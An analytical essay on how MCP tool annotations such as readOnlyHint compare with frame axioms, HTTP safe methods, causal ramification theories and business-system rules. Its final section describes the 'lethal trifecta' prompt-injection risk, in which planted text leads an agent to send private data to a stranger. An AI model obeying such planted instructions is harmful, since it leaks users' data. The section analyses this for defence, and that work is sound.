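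The newest HTTP method, QUERY, shows why it can be better to declare effects on the request than on the operation. Long database queries don't fit well into a GET request, so developers have often sent them by POST, which gives a client no general way to tell that a request only reads. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a method for these queries that is both safe and idempotent. A client could use QUERY for a request that counts rows and POST for one that deletes a table, at the same address, whereas an `execute_sql` tool in MCP has one set of labels for both. A QUERY request is safe only "with regard to the target resource", so the server may still create other resources, for example to store the results.

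### The Google Web Accelerator

The standard separates safe methods from unsafe ones with the stated purpose of letting automated programs fetch pages without causing harm. Google tried this on a large scale in May 2005 with Web Accelerator, a program people installed to speed up browsing. It fetched the pages behind links before the user clicked them.

Jason Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, reported that users of Backpack, a web-based personal organiser made by 37signals, had complained that their pages were disappearing. The company found that the Accelerator was following every link on a page, including "delete this" links, which used GET. Gruber (2005), who quoted the post, compared this to ordering everything on a take-out menu and deciding at home what to eat. Backpack used a script to ask for confirmation when someone clicked a delete link in the browser, but the Accelerator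 fetched the link without running the script.

The evidence is good but not entirely consistent. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, describes deleted accounts, whereas Fried's post describes deleted pages. Some readers of the post tested the Accelerator and saw it fetch only links that a site had specially marked, and one suspected instead that Google's servers were showing people pages meant for other users. But Marissa Mayer of Google told Hicks that the program skipped links with a question mark in the address, which implies that it did follow ordinary links. The rule rested on the assumption that links that performed actions would contain a question mark, and Mayer conceded that this might be wrong. Another user told Hicks that the Accelerator kept signing him out of his email, apparently by following the sign-out link.

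People disagreed about whom to blame. Fried agreed that a deletion should technically be behind a button, which can send a POST request, but thought Google should have known that many sites departed from the standard. The standard at the time said that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything but retrieve, and Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed to the separate document that defines such phrases. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals read the definition as allowing developers to depart from a "should not" for good reasons. In his view, many had thought a login page was reason enough, because until then only people had got past it. The current standard is stricter. If an address such as `page?do=delete` performs an unsafe action, the owner must disable that action for requests that use a safe method.

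37signals blocked the Accelerator within half an hour of working out the cause. The 37signals delete links had always been mislabelled, but this had done little damage because people read the word "delete" before clicking. The mistake became dangerous when a program started to act on the HTTP method alone. A host that runs every tool marked `readOnlyHint: true` without asking relies on the label much as the Accelerator did, and a tool's author who has only watched people use the tool may have missed a wrong label, as 37signals did.

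### Scope, closure and checking

These declarations can be compared with one another and with the MCP labels by their scope, closure and checking. Scope is the set of fluents that a declaration covers. Closure is a promise that everything the declaration doesn't list stays the same. Checking is the process, if any, that verifies the declaration against the operation's actual behaviour.

| Declaration | Scope | Closure | Checking |
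|---|---|---|---|
| Write set | the variables in the specification | the procedure changes nothing outside the list | a proof or analysis of the code, if anyone does one |
| Change axiom | one fluent, across all procedures | no procedure outside the list changes the fluent | none in the logic, which takes the axiom as a premise |
| Effect system | regions of the program's memory | the code has no effects beyond those in its type | the compiler |
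| Frame rule | the memory and variables that the logic describes | any fact about separate memory survives, given the side condition | a proof about the code |
| HTTP safe method | changes that the client requests | none, since the server may have further effects | none in the protocol |

Closure, the rule that anything a declaration leaves out stays unchanged, lets a short declaration replace many frame axioms, but it also makes a false declaration more harmful. If a write set omits the student's address and the procedure erases it anyway, a reader who trusted the write set won't check the address, though a reader without one might have. Languages with effect systems can rely on closure because the compiler checks the code. HTTP is weaker but consistent, since it has neither closure nor checking. The standard doesn't require a server to leave everything else unchanged, and a client couldn't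 find out whether it had.

MCP's `readOnlyHint: true` means that a tool doesn't modify its environment. This amounts to an empty write set, the strongest closure possible. However, the specification doesn't define "environment", and the protocol has no step that compares the hint with the tool's code.

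## What each label lets an agent conclude stays unchanged

A host or agent that treats `readOnlyHint: true` as an empty write set is using the label in place of frame axioms. The reasoning behind this, which one might call the substitution argument, runs as follows:

1. To plan its next step, an agent has to know what a call leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.
2. A tool's labels declare what kinds of effect the tool may have.
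3. Whatever a true declaration rules out stays as it was.
4. Therefore, true labels can give an agent the knowledge it needs of what a call leaves unchanged.

At least one host already relies on this reasoning for more than confirmation prompts. *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming assistant, handles several tool calls that the model requests together. Codex runs calls concurrently if their tools have `readOnlyHint: true`, and one after another if the label is false or missing. Running calls concurrently is safe only if none of them changes anything that another one reads, and a logician would need frame axioms to prove that. An older Codex setting runs all of a server's tools concurrently whatever their labels, which the article calls dangerous for servers that offer both queries and changes.

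Premise 1 is hard to dispute, and premise 3 is close to a truism. The weak point is the step to the conclusion, because premise 2 doesn't guarantee that the labels rule out enough changes. For example, "This tool may change something" is true of nearly every tool and rules out nothing. How much a label rules out depends on its exact wording. Suppose for now that every label is true and that tools have only direct effects.

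### The labels as axioms

Let do(t, s) be the situation after calling tool t, with some particular arguments, in situation s. Let E be the set of fluents that make up the tool's environment, whatever its author took that to include. Each label has one value that rules something out:

| Label | Reading in logic |
|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | for every F in E, F(do(t, s)) = F(s) |
| `destructiveHint: false` | for every F in E and every item x, if F(x, s) then F(x, do(t, s)) |
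| `idempotentHint: true` | for every F in E, F(do(t, do(t, s))) = F(do(t, s)) |
| `openWorldHint: false` | there is some limited set D such that F(do(t, s)) = F(s) for every F outside D |

The opposite values rule out nothing. `readOnlyHint: false` means that a tool "may modify its environment", so a tool that never modifies it can also have this label.

The **read-only** label amounts to a frame axiom for every fluent in E, so for the tracker with 500 fluents it replaces 500 axioms. It also implies idempotence, which follows from substituting do(t, s) for s, and that two read-only calls give the same answers in either order, which is the fact Codex needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the label as meaning that a tool "only reads data and has no side effects". This definition leaves out the tool's environment, so a developer who learned the label from the guide would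 extend the axiom to fluents outside E, such as the number of paid requests left this month.

**Non-destructive.** The formula in the table is half of a frame axiom. It keeps true statements true, but a full frame axiom would also keep false statements false. After a non-destructive call, the agent can still rely on "Maya commented on issue 12", but not on "issue 12 has three comments", "nobody has objected" or "the latest comment is Maya's", because the tool may have added comments. Status reports tend to contain many statements like these, such as "no other issue is blocking the release", which becomes false as soon as somebody adds another blocking issue.

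Even this half depends on reading the specification literally. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop in which every tool declares its effects. They class a call as an ordinary write if it can be corrected later and as destructive if it can't be taken back. Changing a delivery address is therefore an ordinary write, even though it replaces the old address, while sending an email is destructive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly equates "destructive" with "irreversible". If a tool is "not destructive" in this sense, an agent can conclude that somebody could repair the change, but not that any particular fact survived it. A host deciding whether to interrupt the user is probably better off with the definition based on reversibility, but an agent deciding which old facts to keep needs the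 literal one, and a single flag can't convey both.

**Idempotent.** The formula compares the situation after two calls with the situation after one, but compares neither with s, the situation before the first call. A tool that erased the whole tracker would satisfy it, because a second call would have nothing left to erase. Idempotence is independent of how serious the effect is. In EffectWorld, moving an event and cancelling an order are idempotent, while creating an event and putting an item in a shopping cart are not.

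**Closed-world.** The label implies that a limited set D exists but doesn't list its members, so the agent learns that some fluents are safe from the call but not which ones. For example, one file server documented on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, sets `openWorldHint: false` on all its file tools, whether they read files or overwrite them. The server also has a tool, `list_allowed_directories`, that returns the directories the server can read from and write to. An agent that has called this tool has something close to D and can conclude that files elsewhere are safe.

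### An issue tracker with five tools

Suppose the project manager's tracker offers five tools: `get_issue`, `search_issues`, `add_comment`, `close_issue` and `delete_project`. The agent cares about eight fluents:

- issue status
- issue text
- comments
- whether the project exists
- watchers' inboxes
- repository files
- the billing total
- the calendar

The tracker's own database holds the first four. The company keeps its mail, code, billing and calendar in other systems. The author has labelled all five tools closed-world.

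There are 40 pairs of a tool and a fluent. A pair yields a full frame fact if the agent can conclude that the call leaves the fluent's value unchanged, whatever that value was. The write sets in the table list what each tool's own code changes.

| Tool | Other labels that rule something out | Frame facts from labels | Write set | Frame facts from write set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_issue` | read-only | 8 | empty | 8 |
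| `search_issues` | read-only | 8 | empty | 8 |
| `add_comment` | non-destructive | 0 | comments | 7 |
| `close_issue` | idempotent | 0 | issue status | 7 |
| `delete_project` | idempotent | 0 | issue status, issue text, comments, project exists | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | | 34 |

The labels yield 16 full frame facts, all from the two read-only tools. The write sets yield all 34 frame facts, since the tool changes the fluent in the other six tool-fluent pairs.

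The remaining labels also support some conclusions. `destructiveHint: false` on `add_comment` gives up to eight half-axioms, so the agent can still treat issue 12 as open after posting a comment. The exact number depends on what the label implies about a number such as the billing total, which is unclear because a new charge changes the total but leaves every earlier charge in place. The 40 pairs have 80 half-axioms, of which the labels supply at most 40 and the write sets supply 68. `idempotentHint: true` on the last two tools gives 16 facts about an immediate repeat of a call, but none about the first call.

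The closed-world label could let an agent conclude much more if it came with a list of what D contains. If the agent knew that D was the tracker's own database, it could conclude that the three writing tools leave the inboxes, files, billing total and calendar unchanged. That would add 12 facts and bring the total to 28, so the write sets would contribute only the last six. But the agent can't tell from `openWorldHint: false` what the tracker stores. The label would also be true of a tracker that stored the code, where `delete_project` might delete the repository files.

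A tool's labels and its write set support different conclusions once the agent changes something. Suppose an agent looks up two facts for a status report, that issue 12 is open and that the release is on Friday, and then closes issue 30 before finishing the report. It can't conclude from the labels of `close_issue` that either fact still holds, so a careful agent would look both up again. The write set contains only issue status, so an agent that has it would still need to recheck issue 12 but not the calendar.

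`close_issue` and `delete_project` also share the same labels: destructive, idempotent and closed-world. Closing an issue counts as destructive because it overwrites the old status, but anyone can change the status back, whereas `delete_project` wipes out the whole project. A host that relies only on labels has to show the same warning for both, and a user who closes issues all day will soon stop reading it.

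### Opposite defaults

The 1985 abstract *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* states the inertia assumption as "Generally, things remain as they were". MCP takes the opposite approach by default, setting each of its four labels to the value that rules nothing out.

Suppose nobody has declared anything about the tracker's five tools. A STRIPS program would treat them as actions with empty add and delete lists, and would predict that no call changes anything. It would derive 40 frame facts, 34 true and 6 false. A host that follows MCP's defaults would derive none, so it would avoid the 6 false facts but miss the 34 true ones.

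Each default suits the setting it comes from. The inertia assumption is for someone who has listed the effects of every action and wants to infer what stays unchanged. An effect missing from that list is some evidence that the action doesn't have it, because the author would have included it. A missing MCP label is much weaker evidence. The Model Context Protocol maintainers made the labels optional to make servers easier to write, and many servers have none, so a missing label may only mean that the author didn't get round to adding it. The possible errors also differ in severity. Wrongly assuming that `delete_project` changes nothing can make somebody lose the project, while wrongly assuming that `get_issue` might change something only adds a prompt or another lookup.

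In practice, the pessimistic default may apply to the host but not to the model. The maintainers report that hosts vary in how strictly they follow it. The host also reads the labels, and the model may never receive them. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the first models they trained were given only each tool's name, description and parameters. If such a model has read that issue 12 is open, it will presumably still treat it as open after an unlabelled call, since nothing in its context suggests otherwise. The host asks the user for permission because the call might change anything, but once the user agrees, the model carries on as if the call had changed only what its name suggests.

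### Effects that depend on the call

A frame axiom concerns an action together with its arguments, but a label has to hold for every call. Written out in full, `readOnlyHint: true` means that for every fluent F in E, every situation s and every possible argument x:

F(do(t(x), s)) = F(s)

A label is false if even one argument makes the tool violate it. Suppose the tracker gains a sixth tool, `run_query`, which runs any SQL query, as `execute_sql` does. True labels for it would supply none of the eight new frame facts. A fixed write set would supply only four, because it would have to include all four fluents in the database. Yet if the agent uses the tool to count the open issues, all eight fluents stay unchanged.

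*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to change the MCP specification, describes the same problem in a `manage_files` tool, which has to declare `destructiveHint: true` because it can delete as well as read. The results it lists include needless confirmation dialogs and language models avoiding tools marked destructive. The proposal would let a host send the intended arguments to the server before the call and receive labels for that call alone. As of February 2026, it was a draft with a sponsor.

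Write sets can also depend on a call's arguments. In EffectWorld, the declaration for `update_event` contains a pattern, `event:{event_id}`, which the system fills in for each call. If the agent updates event 7, the pattern becomes `event:7` and every other event stays unchanged. With a pattern like this on `close_issue`, the agent that closed issue 30 wouldn't have to check issue 12 again. When the argument isn't known during analysis, the pattern widens to cover all events. Patterns help much less with `run_query`, because its argument is a query rather than the name of a record, and somebody would have to write a program that parses the SQL and works out which tables it changes.

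For some tools even the arguments aren't enough. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for attacks on agents, records the effects of 24 office tools, 14 of them read-only. For the other ten it notes, among other things, whether the effect stays local or reaches other people:

- For four tools, such as `delete_file`, the effect is always local.
- For `share_file`, it always reaches other people.
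- For `send_email`, `create_calendar_event` and the tool that adds participants to an event, it depends on the arguments, for example on whether a recipient is external.
- For `reschedule_calendar_event` and `cancel_calendar_event`, it depends on the current state of the calendar.

To find out whom a rescheduled meeting affects, you have to look up who is invited. Two calls with the same arguments, a day apart, can affect different people if somebody adds a client to the invitation overnight. So no fixed label could exactly describe whom or what half of the ten tools affect. Reiter's successor state axiom can express this because its conditions P(x, a, s) and N(x, a, s) depend on both the action, with its arguments, and the situation. An MCP label is a constant used in place of a function of both, so it has to cover the worst case.

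The proposed exchange with the server could in principle handle the calendar too, because the server can look up the participants before it replies. But the reply would only be accurate for that moment, and somebody could still add the client before the call runs.

### A retry after someone else's change

If a colleague performs action b between two identical calls t, the situation after the retry is do(t, do(b, do(t, s))), and the idempotence axiom doesn't apply to it directly.

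Retrying an action t after a colleague's action b is still harmless if t and b commute, meaning that they have the same combined effect in either order. If t closes issue 12, the actual sequence is t, b, t. When t and b commute, this has the same outcome as t, t, b. Because t is idempotent, that has the same outcome as t, b, which is what would have happened without the retry. Closing the issue again therefore does no harm if the colleague posted a comment. The proof fails if the colleague reopened the issue, because closing and reopening don't commute.

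Idempotence and commutativity don't imply each other. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, by Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov, gives the examples of adding to a counter, which commutes with other additions but is not idempotent, and deleting, which is idempotent but does not commute. Commutativity is a property of a pair of operations, and it often depends on the current state. A commutativity label on `close_issue` would have to cover every other operation anyone might perform on the tracker, including a click in a browser. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that commutativity should be declared on the shared resource, not on the tool.

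The labels settle one case, where only read-only calls come between two identical idempotent calls. Read-only calls leave the state unchanged, so the second idempotent call still has no further effect. The host can check that only read-only calls came between them among the calls it forwards itself, but not among anyone else's.

### Eight anomalies

An agent usually carries out a task through a series of calls, and the series can go wrong even when every call works and every label is true. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a flight for €900 and a hotel for €700 in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

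From cases like this they compiled a catalogue of eight anomalies. For each one, they worked out what a host would have to learn from tools, or control about them, to exclude it, and then checked whether MCP's labels can express that. The examples are theirs, slightly shortened:

| Anomaly | Example | Can the labels express what is needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | a payment goes through without a reply, so the agent pays again | only in part, through `idempotentHint` |
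| Missing effect | the agent completes an order, assuming that an unconfirmed payment went through when it did not | no |
| Orphaned compensation | the agent issues a refund for a payment that may never have happened | no |
| Residue | the agent abandons a trip, but the non-refundable flight remains | no |
| Premature effect | an offer letter goes out, and then the approval is denied | no |
| Contaminated effect | invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels | no |
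| Conflicting effects | two coding agents publish incompatible updates to the same file | no; `openWorldHint` indicates only that outside parties are involved |
| Phantom effect | a supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | no |

The first three anomalies come from not knowing whether a call took effect. When a connection breaks, the agent can send the call again, carry on as if it had worked, or try to undo it, and each choice causes one of them if the guess is wrong. Giving up without undoing anything can leave residue, the fourth. Waiting avoids all four, but the task never finishes.

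`idempotentHint` helps with duplicates only where repetition is naturally harmless, as with closing an issue. Payments and comments need something else, since a person may want to make two identical payments. The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to each intended operation. If two requests arrive with the same key, the server treats the second as a retry and carries out the operation only once. A payment tool that takes the key as an argument could truthfully have `idempotentHint: true`, because repeating a call with the same arguments would repeat the key. However, the label doesn't indicate which argument is the key. A host can safely resend the stored request, but a model that composes the call again may make up a new key and pay twice.

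The November 2025 version of MCP added an experimental feature called tasks, which partly addresses missing effects. The server returns an identifier for a long-running operation, and the host can use it to check how the operation ended. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the identifier can get lost on its way to the host, which then still has no way to check.

Seven noes out of eight count less against the labels than they may seem to, because most of the anomalies concern fluents that a call is supposed to change, while frame axioms cover the others. Even a complete set of frame axioms would leave the agent just as uncertain about the payment. Frame facts mostly still hold when a connection breaks. If the agent posts a comment and gets no reply, it doesn't know whether the comment is there, but it can conclude from the write set of `add_comment` that the other seven fluents are the same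 either way. A read-only tool leaves all eight unchanged, so the host can simply try again.

The conflict between the two coding agents is different, because a better account of what each call changes would help. If the agents publish to separate files and neither reads what the other writes, their write sets are enough to prove that the order doesn't matter. The labels can't prove this, because both publishing tools are labeled destructive whichever files they touch. If both agents write to the same file, the write sets show the overlap before either publishes, but something outside the two tools still has to decide which agent goes first.

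## Why a label on a tool misses indirect effects

The counts for the issue tracker were based on the assumption that a call changes only what the tool's own code changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a spoon that moves along with a teacup is a counterexample. Suppose the robot's manufacturer provides a tool, `take_cup`, that takes the cup out of the cupboard and has a write set containing only the cup's position. The write set describes the code accurately, because the code only closes a gripper around the handle and pulls. But if someone has left a spoon in the cup, the call moves the spoon too, so the call's effects can change without any change to the code.

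Indirect effects in general come from facts and rules in the environment, so a label attached to the tool is in the wrong place to describe them. Most symbolic AI programs use a strategy that the encyclopedia, following Drew McDermott, calls "sleeping dog": the program updates the parts of its model that are known to have changed and leaves the rest unchanged. The robot would update the cup's location and the cupboard's contents without considering spoons, because its goal doesn't involve one. This works for making tea, but if the next request is for a spoon, the robot may look in the wrong place. An AI agent that keeps using old facts after each tool call runs the same risk.

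### A rule that contradicts a frame axiom

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter ran into this problem with their university database. Some courses have co-requisites, which a student has to take at the same time. If the physics course requires the physics lab, and Sam, who is taking both, drops the lab, the co-requisite rule requires Sam to leave the physics course too. But under the frame axiom for `dropCourse`, dropping one course leaves every other enrolment unchanged. Sam would then have to stay in physics, so no procedure can satisfy both the axiom and the rule.

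The frame axiom was correct when it was written, but it became wrong when the university adopted a rule about courses. A coarser declaration would have stayed correct. If the write set of `dropCourse` lists the whole "enrolled" table, it allows for the loss of Sam's second enrolment, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone else's enrolment is safe.

A reader of a formal specification can find the contradiction between the axiom and the rule, because both are written there. An agent's host receives the tool's labels but not the rules of the system behind the tool, so it can't check the labels against those rules.

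### Why constraints need causes

In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) defines the ramification problem as reasoning about actions without assuming that their descriptions list every effect. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith suggested the name in 1988, inspired by a 1987 thesis by Jeffrey Finger. Thielscher points out that the thesis was about something else. Finger used the logical consequences of a goal, which he called ramifications, to narrow the search for a plan.

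An obvious approach is to write down state constraints, which are formulas that hold in every possible state of the world, and to let them correct the result of each action. First apply the direct effects, then change as little else as possible until the constraints hold again. Thielscher tests this on a circuit with a battery, two switches in a row and a light. The constraint is that the light is on if and only if both switches are closed:

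switch1 ∧ switch2 ≡ light

At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the light is off. Someone closes switch 1.

1. The direct effect is that switch 1 is closed. By inertia, switch 2 stays closed and the light stays off.
2. This intermediate state violates the constraint, because both switches are closed and the light is off.
3. Turning the light on would repair it. So would opening switch 2.
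4. Each repair changes exactly one further fluent, so a policy of minimal change accepts both.

In the second outcome, closing switch 1 causes switch 2 to open. The constraint permits this because it is a logical formula and doesn't distinguish causes from effects. It implies that if switch 1 is closed and the light is off, then switch 2 is open. Someone who observes the first two facts can correctly infer the third, but closing switch 1 can't cause switch 2 to open.

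Suppose a parent issue in an issue tracker counts as closed if and only if both of its sub-issues are closed. One sub-issue is already closed, and an agent closes the other. If the agent knows only this constraint, it cannot tell whether the parent issue is now closed or the first sub-issue has reopened.

In 1995 McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, proposed replacing constraints with causal rules, which work in one direction only. They write φ ⇒ ψ for the rule that φ's being true makes ψ true. A state S′ is then a possible outcome of an action if it satisfies

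S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢C L}

Here S is the state before the action, E is the set of direct effects, L is any single fact or its negation, and ⊢C means "follows by logic together with the causal rules C". In words, every fact in the new state must carry over from the old one, be a direct effect, or follow from such facts by the rules.

For the circuit, one rule is switch1 ∧ switch2 ⇒ light, and two others turn the light off when either switch is open. In the odd outcome, switch 2 is open and the light is off. The only fact this outcome shares with the old state is that the light is off, and the direct effect is that switch 1 is closed. The rules don't derive "switch 2 is open" from these two facts, so this outcome fails the test. The expected outcome passes because switch 2 has stayed closed, the direct effect closes switch 1, and the first rule then turns the light on.

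Thielscher's version proceeds step by step, which suits long chains of effects. It keeps a list of the effects so far next to the current state, and applies a causal relationship only if its cause is on that list. After the direct effect, the derivation for the circuit continues like this:

1. The list of effects contains "switch 1 closed".
2. One causal relationship is "closing switch 1 turns the light on, provided that switch 2 is closed". Its cause is on the list, its condition holds and the light is still off, so it applies.
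3. The light is now on, and "light on" joins the list.
4. The constraint holds and no other relationship applies, so the derivation ends.

If the light activated a detector, "light on" would be the cause in the next step, and so on down the chain.

The list of effects is necessary because a state alone does not always determine what should happen next. Thielscher gives the example of two switches joined by a spring so that they can't both be closed. Closing either one should open the other. Both cases pass through the same intermediate state, with both switches closed, and differ only in the record of which switch has just moved. An issue tracker that allows one pinned issue at a time works the same way. When someone pins a second issue, the tracker keeps the new one pinned and unpins the old one.

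Thielscher's procedure generates the causal relationships from the constraints and a list of which fluents can influence which, so nobody has to write them all by hand. The circuit's constraint yields ten candidate relationships. Four remain if the switches can influence the light but not each other, and the light can't influence the switches. Prokopenko (2006) later developed a single semantics that covers this approach and McCain and Turner's.

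A constraint can also block an action instead of extending its effects. Fangzhen Lin and Ray Reiter described this distinction in 1994, as Ginsberg and Smith had before them, and McCain and Turner simplify one of Lin and Reiter's examples. An emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow, and the second block is already yellow. If someone tries to paint the first block yellow, it is sensible to conclude that the decree forbids it. Treating the decree as a source of indirect effects would instead make the second block change colour. The co-requisite rule could work either way. If Sam tries to drop the lab, one university's software might also remove Sam from the physics course, while another's might refuse the request. The constraint is the same at both universities, and any label on `drop_course` would presumably be the same too.

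### Why not list every effect with the action?

Thielscher also considers compiling all the indirect effects into the description of each action, which is what fully labelling a tool would amount to. Suppose one master switch belongs to n separate circuits, each with a second switch and its own light. Describing every effect of the master switch takes 2^(n+1) separate laws, one for each combination of switch positions. Ten circuits would take 2,048 laws, compared with 40 causal relationships. Adding a new constraint can also force the author to rewrite every law, while the existing causal relationships stay the same.

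*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) also does without causal rules. It derives indirect effects from an ontology, a formal set of definitions and constraints for a domain. Stated facts persist unless an action deletes them, and all other changes must follow from the direct changes. A derived fact disappears exactly when every set of facts supporting it has lost at least one member. If an action's effects contradict the ontology, the method reports the inconsistency without trying to repair it. The distinction between stated and derived facts resembles the one between primary and secondary facts that McCarthy considered for blocks on a table.

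These methods write the rules differently, but each keeps them with the domain so that the description of an action can stay short. This works because the program can read both the rules and the action's description, while an agent's host cannot.

### What an administrator can add

Suppose the tracker's author published its five tools in January, with the labels and write sets described earlier. In March, an administrator at the project manager's company turns on notifications. From then on, any change to an issue or project sends an email to its watchers, and opening an issue marks the reader's notification about it as read. The notifications arrive in the watchers' inboxes, which are one of the eight fluents relevant to the agent.

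The write sets had supplied 34 frame facts, and four of them are now false because `add_comment`, `close_issue`, `delete_project` and `get_issue` now change the inboxes. The labels had supplied 16 frame facts, all for the two read-only tools, and one of them is now false, the one stating that `get_issue` leaves the inboxes unchanged. The labels produced fewer false facts mainly because they supplied no frame facts for the three writing tools.

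The error about `get_issue` could cause the manager to miss issues that need attention. If the agent uses the manager's account to read thirty issues for a status report, it clears thirty notifications that the manager may rely on to find those issues. The host will probably have run all thirty calls without asking.

The read-only label on `get_issue` may have become false, or it may still be true of the tool's code but no longer support the frame axiom. The specification doesn't settle which, since it leaves "environment" undefined, but the result for the agent is the same either way.

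By June the administrator has connected the tracker to the company's other systems, using three common mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it is | Example | Frame fact that becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database trigger | code in a database that runs whenever a certain table changes | closing an issue adds the hours worked on it to the customer's bill | `close_issue` leaves the billing total unchanged |
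| Webhook | a message that one system sends to another when something happens | the message starts a program that merges the finished code | `close_issue` leaves the repository files unchanged |
| Automation rule | an instruction of the form "when this happens, do that", which an administrator usually enters in a form | closing an issue removes its deadline from the calendar | `close_issue` leaves the calendar unchanged |

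Seven of the 34 write-set facts are now false. The code of `close_issue` has not changed since January, but only three of its seven frame facts still hold: those about the issue text, the comments and the existence of the project.

The author couldn't have declared these effects in January, because the rules didn't exist yet. Waiting until June wouldn't have solved the problem, because two other customers of the same tracker receive the same labels, and one has none of these rules while the other has different ones. A company that writes a server for its own tracker can look up its own rules, but then somebody has to revise the labels whenever an administrator changes a rule.

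### Evidence from business software

Real systems have far more rules than this one. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and other internal business. The environment has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, and agents operate it through MCP tools. In a sample log, a single call produces 88 recorded changes in four tables. One table holds the incidents themselves, and the other three hold performance measurements and deadlines.

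In one example, a workflow lowers an employee's security clearance by one level if the employee has more than three pieces of equipment. A second workflow takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee has. An agent assigns two more items to an employee whose clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment takes the employee over the limit, so the clearance drops, and the second workflow removes equipment the employee already had that now requires a higher clearance. The agent sees two success messages. An accurate write set for the assignment tool would include who has which item, but not the employee's clearance.

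Gupta and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 on 50 long tasks in this environment. When the agents saw only the tools' responses, they completed 22 to 38 percent of the tasks, but only 2 to 8 percent without breaking a constraint. When they also saw a log of every database change, these ranges rose to 32–58 percent and 14–30 percent, respectively. Missing information was therefore part of the problem, but even with the log, most attempts failed or broke a constraint. Newer models would probably make better use of the log, but they can't work out a rule that an administrator recently added by reasoning alone if the tool's response shows no trace of it.

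Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, express the dependence on local rules in a formula:

s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, c)

The next state s′ depends on the current state s, the action a with its arguments, and the configuration c, which is the set of rules, workflows and policies on one customer's system. Administrators keep changing c. A tool's label does not reflect the arguments, the state or the configuration.

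Their experiment measures how much c matters. A model reads a proposed action and predicts which database fields will change and to what. The score is the number of changes in both the prediction and the actual log, divided by the number in either. Four leading models scored about 10 percent without the customer's rules and between 38 and 42 percent with them. On an easier score, which counts a prediction as correct if it names the right field, even with the wrong value, they scored between 11 and 16 percent without the rules and about 60 percent with them. The easier score is closer to what a frame axiom specifies, which is whether a fluent changes at all.

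Nair and colleagues used invented table structures for this test so that models couldn't rely on memory, which probably makes the gap wider than it would be in ordinary use. On real ServiceNow systems, the same four models scored between 29 and 41 percent without seeing any rules, so a model can apparently learn a well-known product's standard behaviour. Training helps less with a customer's own setup. One model that Nair and colleagues trained on logged changes scored 91.6 percent on systems like those in its training data, but about 41 percent on the invented ones, even when it was shown the rules.

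In another test, agents could look up the rules on the live system before predicting. The four leading models then scored between 30 and 32 percent on the invented systems, about three times their score without the rules. This works only if the agent has permission to read the rules. Some outcomes also depend on the order in which the platform runs conflicting rules, and the configuration does not fully show that order.

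### People who react

Some indirect effects don't follow from any rule. In the eighth anomaly in Trofimov and Novikov's *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. If the supplier has ordered steel, for example, the withdrawal succeeds in ending the offer, but the supplier still has the steel. No tool in the agent's session placed that order, so none of them can cancel it.

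Thielscher suggests that one step should cover whatever happens until somebody has a chance to intervene. The notification email goes out at once, so it belongs to the same step as the closed issue. The supplier's order comes later, and the agent could have telephoned in the meantime, so by this guideline the order is a separate event and not a ramification in the strict sense. The distinction matters in practice because withdrawing an offer within a minute may prevent the reaction, while withdrawing it after a day may not. But the developer of `send_offer` has no way to declare how long the agent has before the supplier reacts.

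Reading the configuration doesn't help either, because the supplier's decision isn't in it. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only general protection is to control when outsiders can see an effect, for example by holding the offer back until the buyer is sure of it. This is impossible in a negotiation, where the agent has to send an offer to find out how the other side will respond. The other side may also be an agent, which can react within seconds.

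### Risks that no single tool has

A tool that is harmless alone can also become dangerous when combined with others. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of `search_emails`, whose risk depends on which other tools the agent has. They illustrate this with Willison's lethal trifecta, which is the ability to read private data, receive strangers' text and send messages out. An agent with all three abilities may send the private data to a stranger, because language models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from those that a stranger has planted. Removing any one of the abilities prevents this kind of leak.

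Suppose three tools each supply one ability, and two of them only read. Those two can be labelled read-only, and all three tools' labels can be true. A frame axiom for the tool that fetches a stranger's text would correctly specify that the call leaves the tracker, the files and the calendar unchanged. But the call changes the text in the model's context, which may influence every later call. An author who lists the fluents in the tool's environment is unlikely to think of including the agent.

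*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a small formal version of this problem. The rule {u1, u2} → {f} means that anyone who has capabilities u1 and u2 can also obtain the forbidden capability f. An agent with only u1 can't obtain f, and neither can one with only u2, but the two together can. Checking each agent separately therefore doesn't prove that the pair is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) likewise concludes that agents provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group.

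The rule for data theft has three conditions, so even a check of every pair of tools would miss it. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security specialists have known about such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks, Spera found that 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. That figure covers ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, and doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

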